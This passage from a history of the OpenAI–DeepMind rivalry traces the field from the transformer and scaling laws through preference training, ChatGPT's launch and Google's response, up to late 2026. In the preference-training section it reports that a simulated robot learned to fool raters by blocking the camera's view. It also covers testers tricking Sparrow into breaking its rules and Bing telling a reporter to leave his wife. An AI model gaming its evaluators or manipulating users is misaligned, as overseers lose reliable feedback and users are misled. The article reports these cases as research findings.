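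The researchers expected other large prediction networks to learn similar things. That was a bold conclusion to draw from one collection of shopping reviews, and the network did worse on other kinds of text. It also struggled with long documents, because it read one character at a time and had to store everything it remembered in those 4,096 numbers. Google published a solution two months later.

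### How the transformer works

Most language programs before 2017 used recurrent networks, which read a text in order and update a running summary after each word. These networks tended to lose track of things mentioned much earlier, and they were slow to train because they could not process word 500 until they had finished word 499, however many chips they ran on.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaces the running summary with attention, an operation that connects every token directly to the others.

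1. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. Without the code, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same.
2. From each list it calculates three shorter ones, the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search request, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's contents.
3. To update a token, the network compares that token's query with each key. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the list's length to keep the scores from growing too large.
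4. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so that a slightly higher score gets a much bigger weight.
5. It mixes the values in those proportions, and the result goes into the token's new list.

In symbols, with all the queries, keys and values stacked into tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d* for the length of a key,

attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) × *V*.

The conversion in step 4 is called softmax. It raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. Suppose that for the word "it" in the sentence about the dog, "dog" scores 3, "dinner" scores 1, and the other words score low enough to ignore. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so the new list for "it" contains mostly information about the dog. The model learns this link between "it" and "dog" during training, which sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and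 values. The original transformer ran eight such comparisons in parallel in each layer.

A transformer can do these calculations for every position in a training text at once, so it can use many chips efficiently. Google's larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips and set records for translation from English into German and French. An earlier Google system had used nearly 50 times as much compute for French. But a transformer has to compare every token with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

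### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

Within a year of the transformer's publication, a small group at OpenAI led by Radford applied the idea behind the sentiment neuron to a transformer. But OpenAI went on training Dota bots and robot hands until 2019. Huxiu therefore overstates how sudden the change was when it writes that Sutskever immediately saw the transformer's importance, stopped OpenAI's existing work and moved everything to the new design.

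*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, introduced the first GPT in June 2018. The researchers trained the model on more than 7,000 unpublished books to predict each token from the ones before it. They then trained it further on labelled examples of each task, such as choosing the right ending for a story. It set records on 9 of 12 tests, often beating systems designed for a single task. On one test with only about 2,500 labelled examples, it did worse than an existing system, scoring 56% against 61.7%.

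With GPT-2, in February 2019, OpenAI left out the task-specific training. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as the first GPT. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it learned only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, yet it could do some translation, summarising and question answering. OpenAI had chosen the web pages from links that Reddit users had upvoted. GPT-2 wrote much better than it answered questions, getting just 4% right on one set of factual questions.

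GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues kept almost the same design to test the effect of size alone. They trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. They then gave each version tasks with no examples, one example, or as many as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. On trivia questions, the largest version scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with many. The last score was higher than that of a system that could look up answers in 21 million documents.

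Larger models also gained more from examples, which is the best evidence in the paper for OpenAI's bet on scale. In one test, the model had to supply the last word of a passage. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest version's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10.

GPT-3 also failed at things a child can do. Brown and colleagues reported that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and that it did little better than guessing when asked whether one sentence implied another. They admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, and that retraining the model to fix this would have cost too much. They estimated that the leaked questions made little difference to most scores, and marked the scores they doubted.

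Google's researchers were also building large transformers. Google Brain's 2019 T5 model had 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2. But Google mostly trained such models to fill gaps in a text, then trained them further for each task. OpenAI was ahead mainly in treating next-word prediction as a route to a general system and in paying to test that idea at a much larger scale.

### Why DeepMind's leaders doubted text alone

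According to Huxiu, Hassabis thought that language was not "grounded" and so could not lead to AGI. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of lemons has never tasted one, and it learns which words go together without learning how they connect to the world. Hassabis preferred agents that act and see the consequences. He had good reasons for this, since DeepMind's programs had mastered Atari games and Go by learning that way. He doubted the value of text but not of transformers, which DeepMind used where it saw a need for them. AlphaStar contained one, and John Jumper proposed building AlphaFold 2 around the design.

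Sutskever thought that good compression amounts to intelligence. A program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space, because it only has to record where its guesses were wrong. To reliably complete multiplications it has never seen, such as "37 × 12 =", a model has to be able to multiply. He also thought that language was the most efficient compression of the world that people had, so a model that predicted the next word accurately enough would have to understand what the words described.

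This argument is strong for a perfect predictor but much weaker for a real model, which can lower its loss for a long time by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. Only an expensive experiment could show how much multiplication a model would learn along the way, and at what cost.

Brown and colleagues, who ran the experiment, partly agreed with Hassabis. They wrote that models like GPT-3 lacked experience of the physical world and that pure prediction would probably reach its limits. They suggested adding images, reinforcement learning and goals learned from people. GPT-3's trouble with the question about cheese fits Hassabis's objection, but its success at many other tasks showed that training on text could make a model much more capable than DeepMind's leaders had expected.

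According to Huxiu, DeepMind started work on a large language model in 2020 and planned for 64 billion parameters, then raised its target to 280 billion after OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion. If that is right, GPT-3 led DeepMind to make its model more than four times as large as planned, though the project had already begun. The resulting model, Gopher, appeared in *Scaling Language Models* in December 2021. DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens, the same number OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

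### OpenAI's scaling law

OpenAI had a theory of how large to make GPT-3. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of very different sizes, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as models, training texts and compute grew. The exact shape of the network hardly mattered. A short, wide network could come within 3% of the loss of a tall, narrow one with a similar number of parameters.

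A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute has to decide how to divide it between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as

*N* ∝ *C*^0.73,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *C* is the compute. Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model about 5.4 times larger (10^0.73), but for only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. For the compute that OpenAI later used on GPT-3, their fitted constants imply a model of more than 300 billion parameters, so GPT-3 was rather small by this rule.

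The scaling law allowed OpenAI to estimate the loss of a large model from small, cheap ones before paying for it. By itself, though, the law was a weak argument for building larger models, because ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times as much. The law also predicts only the loss, and Kaplan and colleagues did not know how far a lower loss would help with useful tasks. They suggested that small, smooth improvements in loss might hide large changes in what a model can do, and OpenAI was betting that this was true.

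Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curves could not continue forever. Two of their equations contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, though that estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Training at that point would take less than three times the compute used for GPT-3.

### DeepMind's correction

DeepMind reached a different answer in March 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the amount of compute and varied the model size. A very small model can be trained on a lot of text but is too small to make full use of it, while a very large one uses up the compute after training on little text. The lowest loss is at a size between these extremes, and the researchers tracked how that size changed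 as they increased the compute.

DeepMind's researchers used three methods to estimate the exponent relating optimal model size to compute. They got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, while Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had got 0.73. With an exponent of 0.5, a laboratory with 100 times the compute should build a model 10 times larger and train it on 10 times as much text. With OpenAI's exponent, the model would be 29 times larger but trained on only 3.5 times as much text.

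Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how big each adjustment to the parameters is. Researchers usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, whatever the amount of text, and read off results partway through. Those results understated how well a model would do if its schedule were set for the shorter run. Many of their models were also very small, and the best size follows a slightly different trend for larger models. DeepMind tested the two rules directly by training a model of the size each recommended for 10²¹ operations. The smaller model, with 2.8 billion parameters, beat the one with 4.7 billion.

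Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss,

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*,

in which *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people do not write predictably. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

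Applied to GPT-3, the formula gives an extra loss of 0.06 from the size of the model and 0.25 from the amount of text. Text was by far the bigger problem. To see what OpenAI could have done with the same compute, take the rule of thumb that came out of DeepMind's work, about 20 tokens per parameter. Compute is roughly 6*ND*, so if *D* = 20*N*, it is 120*N*². GPT-3 used about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which gives

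*N* = √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters,

and *D* ≈ 1 trillion tokens. OpenAI could have trained a model less than a third as big on more than three times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from text | Total loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3's compute at 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.96 |
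| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

DeepMind found that these small differences in total loss mattered a great deal in practice. It trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also cost roughly a quarter as much to run as Gopher.

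Chinchilla was an imperfect test. DeepMind had also improved the training method slightly, and four times as much training text is more likely to include the test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large training runs to compare. But the head-to-head test at a smaller scale supported the same conclusion, as did repeats of the fixed-compute experiments on two other datasets, web text and computer code, which gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.53.

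The formula has held up less well than the advice. For a model of 67 billion parameters, it gives an optimum of 4.1 trillion tokens, while DeepMind's first method gives 1.5 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis by outside researchers, reconstructed part of the data and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. DeepMind's margins of error were also implausibly narrow. When the researchers refitted the formula, it agreed with the other two methods and with the figure of about 20 tokens per parameter. The table therefore illustrates the trade-off well, but its figures are not accurate to two decimal places.

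Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the wasted compute on "the race to train larger and larger models", which DeepMind itself had joined with Gopher. Parameter counts were easy to compare and attracted press coverage, and Kaplan and colleagues had given a scientific reason to raise them. Competition with OpenAI probably encouraged DeepMind to build Gopher too big, although both laboratories might have made the same mistake without a rival.

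By 2026 training had changed again. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now train some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users. They also use much more reinforcement learning after training on text, especially on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

### From backflips to chatbots

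A model that predicts text well does not necessarily do what its user wants. Someone who asks GPT-3 for a thank-you note to a neighbour may get a list of similar requests, because web pages contain such lists. OpenAI and DeepMind both addressed this problem with the method from their joint 2017 paper, in which Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The network that learns to predict people's choices between two clips is called the reward model. If it gives clip A a total reward of *R*A and clip B a total of *R*B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

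e^*R*A / (e^*R*A + e^*R*B).

If A has a predicted reward of 2 and B has a predicted reward of 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 73%. If the person picks B, training lowers the reward for A and raises the reward for B. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn more predicted reward, which produces new behaviour for people to judge.

Collecting fresh judgements during training turned out to be important. When Christiano and colleagues collected all of them at the start, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. They also found a weakness that more feedback does not automatically fix. The method rewards whatever people approve of, so an agent can succeed by fooling them. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned instead to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, so that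 it only appeared to be grasping it.

OpenAI's researchers began applying this method to language models in 2019, first to writing style and then to summaries. In March 2022 they described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. The contractors wrote most of these requests themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of nine answers gave the reward model 36 comparisons to learn from. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to earn a high predicted reward, using proximal policy optimization, the algorithm it had used for its Dota bots. It subtracted a penalty from the reward if the model drifted too far from its earlier way of writing, because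 the model could otherwise find strange answers that the reward model overrated.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was 135 times larger. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. The extra training took less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, so it was a far cheaper way for a company to improve a model for its customers than making the model larger.

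The small model was better than the big one at giving people what they had asked for, though it did not know more. The test measured that skill, using contractors from the same group that had trained the model. InstructGPT still made up facts and often accepted false assumptions in a question. On questions about a supplied text, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

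### Sparrow's rules

In September 2022, DeepMind published research on its own chatbot, Sparrow. DeepMind trained Sparrow, a version of Chinchilla, on human preferences much as OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. The main difference was that DeepMind also broke good behaviour down into 23 rules. For example, Sparrow was not to threaten anyone, give medical advice or pretend to have a human body.

Some of the testers chose the best of several replies. Others received one rule and tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it. DeepMind used the results to train a separate model to estimate whether a reply broke a rule, and rewarded Sparrow for replies that people liked and that followed the rules. Developers can see what went wrong from a broken rule more easily than from a general preference, which can hide why someone disliked a reply. But they have to think of the rule first, and DeepMind described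 its list as a starting point that needed input from many more people.

Sparrow could also search the web and show the passage it had based an answer on. When testers asked factual questions, it gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence 78% of the time. Testers who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, about a third of the rate for the same model without this training. A failure rate of 8% would still be high for a product with millions of users, some of whom would certainly try to break the rules. The rules also did little about subtler problems, and DeepMind found that Sparrow could still show bias against particular groups.

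### What each laboratory took from the other's papers

OpenAI built its language models on the transformer, which was developed at Google but not at DeepMind. DeepMind's largest direct contribution to those models before 2022 was its share in the work on human preferences. In 2022, DeepMind published its Chinchilla results. Any competitor could use them at once, because Hoffmann and colleagues included the method, the scaling exponents and the model's size. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameter or token counts, so outsiders cannot check how much it used the Chinchilla results for that model.

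DeepMind learned more from OpenAI than OpenAI did from DeepMind in these years. Because of GPT-3, DeepMind's leaders began to take text seriously, and the model's published details showed them what they had to beat. At first they copied too much from it, including the amount of training data, 300 billion tokens. They discovered the mistake by testing OpenAI's scaling rule, which would have been far harder if OpenAI had kept the rule secret.

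By 2022, DeepMind was capitalising on the transformer in its research. Chinchilla did better than GPT-3 on most of the tests DeepMind reported, and Sparrow could cite its sources. The Chip Letter's criticism that Google and DeepMind failed to capitalise on the transformer was still fair when applied to products. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020 and made InstructGPT the default model for its customers in January 2022. It could therefore learn from what thousands of people typed into a language model, while DeepMind relied mainly on paid testers.

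## ChatGPT and Google's response

By the autumn of 2022 several laboratories had chatbots that could hold a convincing conversation, but few members of the public had used one until OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November. Google could have released a chatbot first but held back. It spent the next three years catching up, and in December 2025 Altman declared an emergency at OpenAI because of competition from Google.

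### The chatbots that stayed inside

The table shows who was allowed to use each laboratory's system just before ChatGPT came out.

| Laboratory | System | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, announced in May 2021 | Staff, and small groups who signed up for a limited demonstration |
| Anthropic | Claude, first trained in early 2022 | Not the public |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, 2022 | Paying developers |
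| Meta | BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Anyone in the United States |
| DeepMind | Sparrow, September 2022 | Paid testers |

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a transformer with 137 billion parameters, which Google trained on 1,024 of its own chips for almost 58 days. Training took about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies to each message. A filter removed the ones that looked unsafe, and LaMDA gave the best of the rest. It could also look things up with a search tool.

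Even with that tool, known sources supported only 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the outside world. When the researchers had it play Mount Everest for a geography lesson, about 30% of its replies contained facts that testers could not trace to a source. Thoppilan and colleagues called this version "just a recipe" for later products.

That error rate would have been a serious problem at Google's scale. Google handles about 10 million searches a minute, according to the host of *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a public conversation at Stanford with Google co-founder Sergey Brin. If LaMDA had answered one in a hundred of those searches with a factual claim, at the same error rate as in the test, it would have given about 27,000 unsupported answers a minute. Some would have been true, but users could not easily have told which.

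DeepMind was just as cautious about Sparrow. Its *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) called Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept". The accompanying paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), said that Sparrow's rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". Hassabis co-authored the paper. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told VentureBeat that the lab had not deployed Sparrow because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". In January 2023 Hassabis told *Time* that DeepMind might open Sparrow to a limited group that year, but it never became a public product.

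Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that December. Someone who searches for running shoes may click on an advertisement, but has much less reason to if a chatbot names a good pair. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a start-up building similar technology, said that people who got a perfect answer every time would not click on any advertisements.

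Google's leaders have since blamed the delay on the chatbot's quality. Brin said in December 2025 that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He also said Google had not taken the transformer seriously enough or invested enough in computing power to scale it up. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai as saying in autumn 2025 that the chatbot "still had a lot of issues". This explanation is more flattering than protecting advertising, but the LaMDA results support it. The two motives also overlap, because a false answer does more damage to a company whose income depends on people trusting its search results.

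Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT came out, but it attracted little interest. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "the reason it was boring was because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did

OpenAI had planned to wait too. Some of its staff were building a "super-assistant" on its latest models, and John Schulman, a co-founder, was working separately on a chat interface. Managers considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard a rumour that Anthropic was building a chatbot and told his staff to release one quickly. One person recalled that they suddenly had to "ship this in two weeks".

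Reuters published this account on 11 June 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. BNN Bloomberg ran the story as *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), and Daily Sabah ran a longer version.

The main claim had already been reported in February 2023, when The New York Times wrote that OpenAI's executives feared competitors would upstage them with their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. In November 2023, The Atlantic named Anthropic as the competitor. Three years after the launch, an article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* said Altman wanted to beat a competitor to market and see how ordinary people would use the technology. It added that some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product.

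These accounts agree closely, but they rely heavily on unnamed people from what was then a small company, so some may share sources. They also fit earlier reports that OpenAI revived its chatbot only after its other product ideas had failed to catch on. OpenAI chose a general chatbot because of those failures, and released it in November because of the rumour.

Altman was in a hurry to release ChatGPT, but his staff expected few people to use it. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool in which employees guessed how many users it would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise that the company had launched it. Developers could already pay to use closely related models, so the main novelties were the chat window and free access.

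OpenAI moved ChatGPT's launch forward by more than three months to beat a chatbot that Altman expected Anthropic to release. Yet Anthropic may not have been about to release one. It says it had held Claude back to do safety research, and it did not launch Claude until March 2023. This explanation makes Anthropic look good, but if it is true, Altman hurried to beat a launch that, unknown to him, Anthropic had not scheduled.

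The rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI therefore only partly explains ChatGPT. Fear of Google explains why OpenAI was founded and why Microsoft funded it, but not the release date. DeepMind had published its Sparrow results two months earlier, but none of these accounts gives Sparrow as a reason for the hurry. Altman was worried about Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former colleagues had founded. Many OpenAI employees had taken the group's departure in late 2020 as a criticism of Altman's approach.

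### The "code red" and Bard's mistake

Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. According to some reports, including The Economist's *Is Google’s 20-year dominance of search in peril?*, Pichai declared it himself. Grant and Metz, who obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Pichai redirected the work of numerous groups and that Google moved people from research, trust and safety, and elsewhere to build AI products before a conference expected in May. Pichai also brought Brin and Larry Page back for several meetings about the response, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*.

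Google had faced competition in search before. The Economist reported a forecast that Google's share of American search advertising would fall to 54% in 2023, from 67% in 2016. Most of the lost share had gone to Amazon, where many shoppers begin looking for products. But Amazon drew away only product searches, while a good chatbot could replace nearly every kind of search.

On 6 February 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In one of Google's advertisements, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. After Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8%, reducing the company's value by about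 $100 billion.

Bard's mistake about the telescope was the kind Google had feared. It was probably not the only reason Alphabet's shares fell, because investors were also comparing Google's announcements that week with Microsoft's. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including wrong figures from a clothing company's accounts, but investors hardly reacted. Bing later told a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft had a small share of the search market, so it had less to lose than Google from such embarrassments.

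Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. In April, Samsung was reported to be considering Bing as the default search engine on its phones. Google reacted with "panic", according to a New York Times report summarised by Fortune (2023), which valued the threatened business at $162 billion.

### What the merger changed

In early 2023 Google was funding two separate efforts to build large language models. Its California researchers had built LaMDA and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, while DeepMind had built Chinchilla and Sparrow. The two groups used different software and competed for the same chips.

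The merger on 20 April put DeepMind and Google Brain under Hassabis. Jeff Dean of Google Brain became chief scientist of Google DeepMind and of Google's remaining research division. The new unit pooled the two groups' computing power and began work on a single family of models, Gemini, which would handle images and sound as well as text.

Pooling the chips was useful, but it cannot have been the whole benefit. If the two groups had equal amounts of compute and each was training a model like Chinchilla, doubling the compute would lower the model's loss by about 0.02, according to DeepMind's formula. That is less than half of the improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla, which DeepMind achieved with no extra compute. Google probably gained at least as much from combining the two groups' ideas and ending duplicate work.

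The merger also changed Hassabis's job. He had once hoped to build AGI with a small group of elite scientists, but he now ran the unit responsible for Google's answer to ChatGPT. When Mallaby visited at the end of April and asked how he was, Hassabis said it was wartime and that OpenAI and Microsoft had driven their tanks onto DeepMind's lawn.

Mallaby argues that Hassabis had almost no choice, because OpenAI would not wait even if he wanted AGI to arrive more slowly. He could either go at full speed or leave the field and lose his influence. This describes Hassabis's position well, but it makes Google's response look more inevitable than it was. Google could have put a chatbot into its search engine to protect its advertising without trying to build the most capable model.

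### Gemini's difficult start

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. It said that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on the 57-subject exam DeepMind had used to test Chinchilla, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4.

The two scores came from different methods. Gemini Ultra worked through each question step by step, and Google combined 32 attempts, while GPT-4 was given five worked examples and answered once. When tested the same way as GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which was lower than GPT-4's score. Google had also edited a promotional video to make Gemini seem to respond to live speech and video, although its staff had used still pictures and written prompts. The public could not try Gemini Ultra until February 2024.

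That same month, Google suspended Gemini's ability to make pictures of people because it had produced historically inaccurate ones, and admitted it had "missed the mark". Fortune (2024) reported that Brin told an audience Google was still not sure why its model "leans left in many cases". He said this was unintentional and that any company's text model would produce strange output if tested deeply enough. In May, Google began putting AI-written summaries at the top of its search results for everyone in the United States, and some included advice to eat glue and rocks.

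Google had not released LaMDA to the public, partly because it might embarrass the company in ways like these. After ChatGPT launched, Google accepted the embarrassment and corrected mistakes after release.

### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. The model did very well on tests of mathematics, programming and understanding images. Alphabet's shares had risen about 8% by mid-December, according to Fortune (2025).

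Altman had already warned his staff to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds" because of Google. On 1 December he declared his own "code red" in a memo that Goldman describes. OpenAI would focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including its advertising plans. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote. He also promised to release, within about a week, a new model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

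OpenAI was in a much better position than Google had been three years earlier. ChatGPT had 800 million users a week, while the Gemini app had 650 million a month. The gap was even larger than it looks, because many people who use an app in a given month don't use it every week. OpenAI's weakness was money, since it was counting on raising another $100 billion, whereas Google could pay for its models out of its profits.

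Altman said around the same time that Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025). But Google was already alarmed enough by then to have declared its code red and merged its laboratories, and it still took until late 2025 to worry OpenAI this much. Brin's explanation seems better. He thinks Google underinvested after 2017 and recovered because it already had its own chips, enormous data centres and a long history of neural network research.

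The recovery impressed investors, and Alphabet's value briefly passed $4 trillion in January 2026, according to Storyboard18's *Gemini 3 boosts Google’s AI momentum, but race remains wide open* (2026). Hassabis said that month that he and Pichai talked every day about releasing products faster. He called the competition the most ferocious the technology industry had ever seen, according to The News International's *DeepMind, Google CEOs sync daily to accelerate AI race against OpenAI*.

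### Public disputes

OpenAI and Google have repeatedly made announcements at almost the same time. OpenAI revealed its video generator Sora on 15 February 2024, hours after Google announced Gemini 1.5. On 13 May, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, one day before Google's annual developers' conference. OpenAI may have chosen these dates to draw attention away from Google, although announcements this frequent will sometimes coincide by chance.

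In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued publicly over when to announce their results on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Hassabis wrote that his team had waited because the organisers had asked all AI laboratories to let independent experts check the results and the students be recognised first. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked his team only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so.

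Both men may have been telling the truth. Google DeepMind had a formal arrangement with the organisers and OpenAI did not, so the two could easily have received different requests. The arrangement also meant that the contest's own officials graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its answers. Both models scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold, so a stricter marker could have reduced either result to silver by deducting one point.

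OpenAI was more clearly in the wrong that October. Kevin Weil, one of its vice-presidents, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site marked a problem as open if Bloom knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Hassabis replied, "this is embarrassing", and Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers is still useful, and in the months that followed, AI models solved some Erdős problems that were really open.

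### Google falls behind again in 2026

Google soon lost its lead. By the spring Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from business customers because of its programming tool Claude Code, according to Newsbeast's *Το ατελείωτο «Game of Thrones» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. OpenAI moved more resources to its own programming tool, Codex. Much of the fiercest competition was now between Altman and Amodei. At an AI summit, the two refused to join hands when India's prime minister asked the executives on stage to do so. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company ranks AI models, called the competition "all-out war between these guys", according to Daily Sabah.

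Google was late with its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. According to Mint's *The next AI race won't be about the smartest model*, Google's main model for carrying out tasks in July was still Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its line of smaller and faster models. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5. Some people at Google told Axios that low morale was partly to blame for the delay.

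In *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, Alberto suggested that Google had fallen behind on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic were betting that AI programs would soon write better AI programs. In Alberto's theory, Hassabis doubted that this would lead to AGI and preferred world models, which learn to simulate physical surroundings. This would fit his old belief that a machine cannot understand the world from text alone. But Alberto called the theory informed speculation. Google had intended to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, and missing that deadline is poor evidence of a deliberate choice.

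### Hassabis becomes chair

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had started DeepMind's deep-learning team and helped lead its work on Atari games, took charge of Gemini, the Gemini app and frontier research, but not the title of chief executive. Hassabis continued to advise Pichai on AGI and to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Nolan reported that Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%.

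Hassabis presented the move as his own decision, writing that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". He had said something similar in April, well before Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its deadline. *Forget the chatbot wars* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that, at a London event for Mallaby's biography, he described a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered much more than the commercial race. In his August memo, quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*, he also wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". If so, the announcement partly formalized an existing arrangement.

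A less generous explanation also fits the timing. Google was behind its two main competitors and losing well-known researchers, and Kavukcuoglu told staff that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Pichai may have wanted someone in charge who would think about Gemini all day. Hassabis may have wanted to stop doing that, so the two explanations could both be true. The published memos do not show who first suggested the change.

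### The position at the end of 2026

Google retook the lead in October with Gemini 4. It released a model called Argon that month and a stronger one, Carbon, on 28 October, at first only to selected users. Carbon, which specialises in finding and fixing security flaws, took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, with a score of 59. OpenAI and Anthropic had led the index for most of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*.

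Google's lead lasted three weeks at most. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 65. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But Neon did about as well as Fable 5.2 at programming, at roughly half the cost per task.

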